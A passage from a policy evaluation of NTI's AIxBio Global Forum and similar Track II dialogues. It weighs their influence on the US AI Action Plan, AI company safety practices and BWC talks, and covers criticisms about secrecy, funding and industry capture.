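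The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a closer case. The plan requires institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Earlier that year, NTI had responded to the government's request for ideas and urged it to make safeguards for AI and biology a priority. NTI lists that submission among the Forum's activities. The submission therefore reached the relevant officials before the plan was published.

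NTI may have helped keep the screening requirement in place when the administration changed, but its submission is only one of many possible reasons the requirement survived. The government received more than 10,000 submissions, and the April 2024 framework had already tied federal research money to screening. Stronger evidence of NTI's influence would be an official's account of why the requirement survived, or wording in the plan that appeared only in NTI's submission.

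It is unconfirmed whether any other national AI plan cites one of these forums. NTI examined national AI strategies around the world and found that none dealt with biosecurity, which provides a baseline for measuring later changes. The case for the Forum's influence would be stronger if countries whose experts belong to it now add biosecurity to their plans and similar countries without members do not.

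### Company conduct

A company's safety document can show unusually clearly which outside organisation supplied a testing method and how the company used it. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named SecureBio as the developer of two tests, one of virology knowledge and one of whether the model could design DNA that evades screening. SecureBio now advises the Forum's evaluation group, but the tests existed before the group did, so the credit for them belongs to SecureBio rather than the group.

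It is unconfirmed whether any frontier developer's system card, safety framework or access policy cites anything the Forum has produced. The evaluation group has not yet published its reporting template, which could make such citations easy to find because a developer would either fill it in or not.

Several large developers now practise managed access by checking the users of their most capable biological tools, but NTI's framework is probably not the reason. NTI published it in January 2026, after OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind a waiting list in 2020 and Google DeepMind had restricted access to AlphaFold 3 on its release in 2024. Companies also have their own reasons to vet users, such as legal liability and the wish to keep valuable models from competitors.

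Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS over the data from its DNA screening study is better evidence that the meetings changed something. IBBIS already existed, its role is public, and Microsoft's researchers used it. They might have found another custodian, but none with quite the same purpose was available. However, the arrangement covers only that study's data and does not change how Microsoft releases AI models.

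### How soon influence could show

Research on Track II talks suggests that two or three years is often too soon to expect a change in policy. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, describes influence in three stages. The talks first affect how participants think. Participants then have to make the ideas acceptable to a wider group at home before officials might adjust policy. Many dialogues never get past the first stage.

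Arms control cases give a rough idea of how long such meetings might take to influence policy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came six years after the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty 15 years after it, but historians still dispute how much Pugwash contributed to either. The toxic-molecule experiment of 2021 appeared as evidence in the OPCW working group's report more than four years later, even though Spiez staff had regular contact with the OPCW.

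The Oslo talks of 1993 produced an agreement in less than a year. They are a poor guide to what the AI forums can achieve, because Israeli and Palestinian leaders both wanted a deal and officials took over the talks once one seemed possible. No government has given the AIxBio Global Forum or INHR's group that kind of backing.

No BWC Review Conference has taken place since the Forum and INHR's group on biology began work in 2024, so these meetings could not have changed a final decision there. Legislatures are only a little faster. The EU, for example, took three years to adopt the AI Act after the European Commission proposed it in 2021.

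Frontier developers work much faster than treaty negotiators. They release new models every few months and can revise a safety framework without anyone's permission. Finding no clear sign of the forums' influence in company documents would therefore be more discouraging than finding none in treaty texts.

Some earlier signs could be visible by now. A delegation might cite a forum's report in a working paper, a testing organisation outside the Forum might adopt its terms, or participants might move into government jobs. These would show that ideas had spread beyond the meetings, although the ideas could still have no effect.

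### The Forum against its own goals

NTI set out in its 2024 white paper what the Forum should become and do. Several of the goals are specific enough to check.

| Goal in 2024 | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Become an independent entity with dedicated staff in two to three years | NTI still presents the Forum as one of its own projects and mentions no separate organisation | Not yet met; the period runs to mid-2027 |
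| Show that key stakeholders are adopting its solutions | NTI's page for the Forum gives no example of an adopter | Not shown |
| Develop a shared vision of risks and benefits | More than 35 experts signed the 2025 statement; NTI has published two horizon scans | Partly met, mainly on risks |
| Establish and guide a research agenda | NTI published an agenda in 2024 and describes it as evolving | Begun; its effect on research is unclear |
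| Disseminate tools and good practice | The evaluation group has announced four products | Mostly still to come |
| Include industry and the public sector in its governance | NTI names members from both, but no governing body | Not shown |
| Be open about its finances | NTI does not name the Forum's funders on its page | Not met in public |

NTI aims to make the Forum independent by mid-2027. It has done this before with IBBIS, which had a director and a steering group before its launch. NTI's page for the Forum mentions nothing comparable.

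The white paper's test is whether others adopt the Forum's solutions. By that test, an NTI project whose reporting template several laboratories used would be a better result than an independent Forum with a board and staff but no adopters, so hurrying independence might be a mistake.

The adoption goal is the more worrying one because NTI has offered little that anyone could adopt. A horizon scan contains nothing for a government to comply with, and the 2025 statement calls for cooperation but sets out no practice to follow. NTI's framework for managed access is practical, but Carter and Butchello published it as their own work, so a developer that followed it would only indirectly be adopting a product of the Forum.

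NTI also planned for its working groups to be temporary, but its two original groups, on biodesign tools and on horizon scanning and evaluations, were still running in August 2026. They may have more to do because the technology keeps changing. However, a group without a closing date has no natural point when someone must assess whether it has succeeded.

### Criticisms and replies

NTI conceded much of the case that the forums lack authority in the white paper. It proposed working with standards bodies and gathering a group of willing governments, but the Forum has not yet named such a group. The official process has authority but may still produce nothing. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie noted that the BWC Working Group had five working days left. Delegations had by then held 55 days of substantive meetings since 2023 without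 adopting a report.

The published participant lists overlap, which supports the complaint that the same people keep meeting. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience belongs to the Forum and took part in NTI's Munich meetings in both 2024 and 2025. Organisers can reply that people need time to understand one another. The American and Chinese participants in the dialogue on autonomous weapons talked for years before they agreed on testing practices. Continuity helps with that work, but it can also make support look broader than it is. Concordia AI helps to run the Forum's evaluation group and has endorsed INHR's recommendations, so agreement between those two projects partly reflects the views of a single organisation.

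In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for a network of AI advisers in Washington. Critics told him that the network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and to rules that might favour the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy has also paid for NTI's biological programme and for the report on the 2025 Munich exercise. NTI replies in the white paper that the Forum's leaders should protect it from undue influence by any one organisation or government.

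There is no evidence that a donor altered the Forum's conclusions. The players in Munich disagreed openly about most of the measures, which would be odd if the funder had wanted a particular verdict. But a donor can still have an effect by funding work on engineered pandemics when another subject has no sponsor. NTI could answer much of this criticism by publishing who pays for the Forum and how much.

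Secrecy makes each of these complaints harder to settle. NTI acknowledged in the white paper that openness is "critical for international engagement and building effective norms", but it also has to keep dangerous information from attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a method for defeating safeguards, but not budgets, attendance figures or the names of members who are happy to be identified. Rubinson's trouble with the Pugwash archive shows the long-term effect of secrecy, as historians still cannot say with confidence what those meetings achieved.

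Another objection is that companies gain a reputation for responsibility without changing anything. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, gave a similar reason when it resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitude. The case is relevant because NTI considered the Partnership as a possible home for the Forum.

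NTI argued in the white paper that effective AI governance needs the industry's support. Outsiders do have to talk to the people who build models to learn how the models behave. But NTI has asked very little of developers in return, and its 2025 recommendations included no tasks for them. This does not show that any company has used the Forum as cover. The critics would be proved right if a company cited its membership when arguing against regulation while declining to adopt the Forum's practices.

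Finally, critics object to the emphasis on catastrophe, as in TIME's complaint about the lone terrorist with a virus. Many governments in the Global South have more immediate concerns. At the New Delhi conference in December 2025, attended by diplomats and experts from more than 80 countries, India's foreign minister promoted a framework for implementing the BWC nationally. A country could need the measures in it even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. According to The Tribune, they cover identifying high-risk agents, overseeing research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, reporting, incident management and training.

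NTI replies that an engineered pandemic would cross borders, and it promised in the white paper to take account of differences in how countries perceive risk. The first point is persuasive, and some measures, such as equipping laboratories to detect unusual outbreaks quickly, are useful whether the cause is natural or deliberate. The Forum's own publications are less useful to a health ministry because they mostly describe what AI models can do and how to test them. CEPI's workshop in Nairobi came closer to meeting local needs because participants could still influence the tool under discussion.
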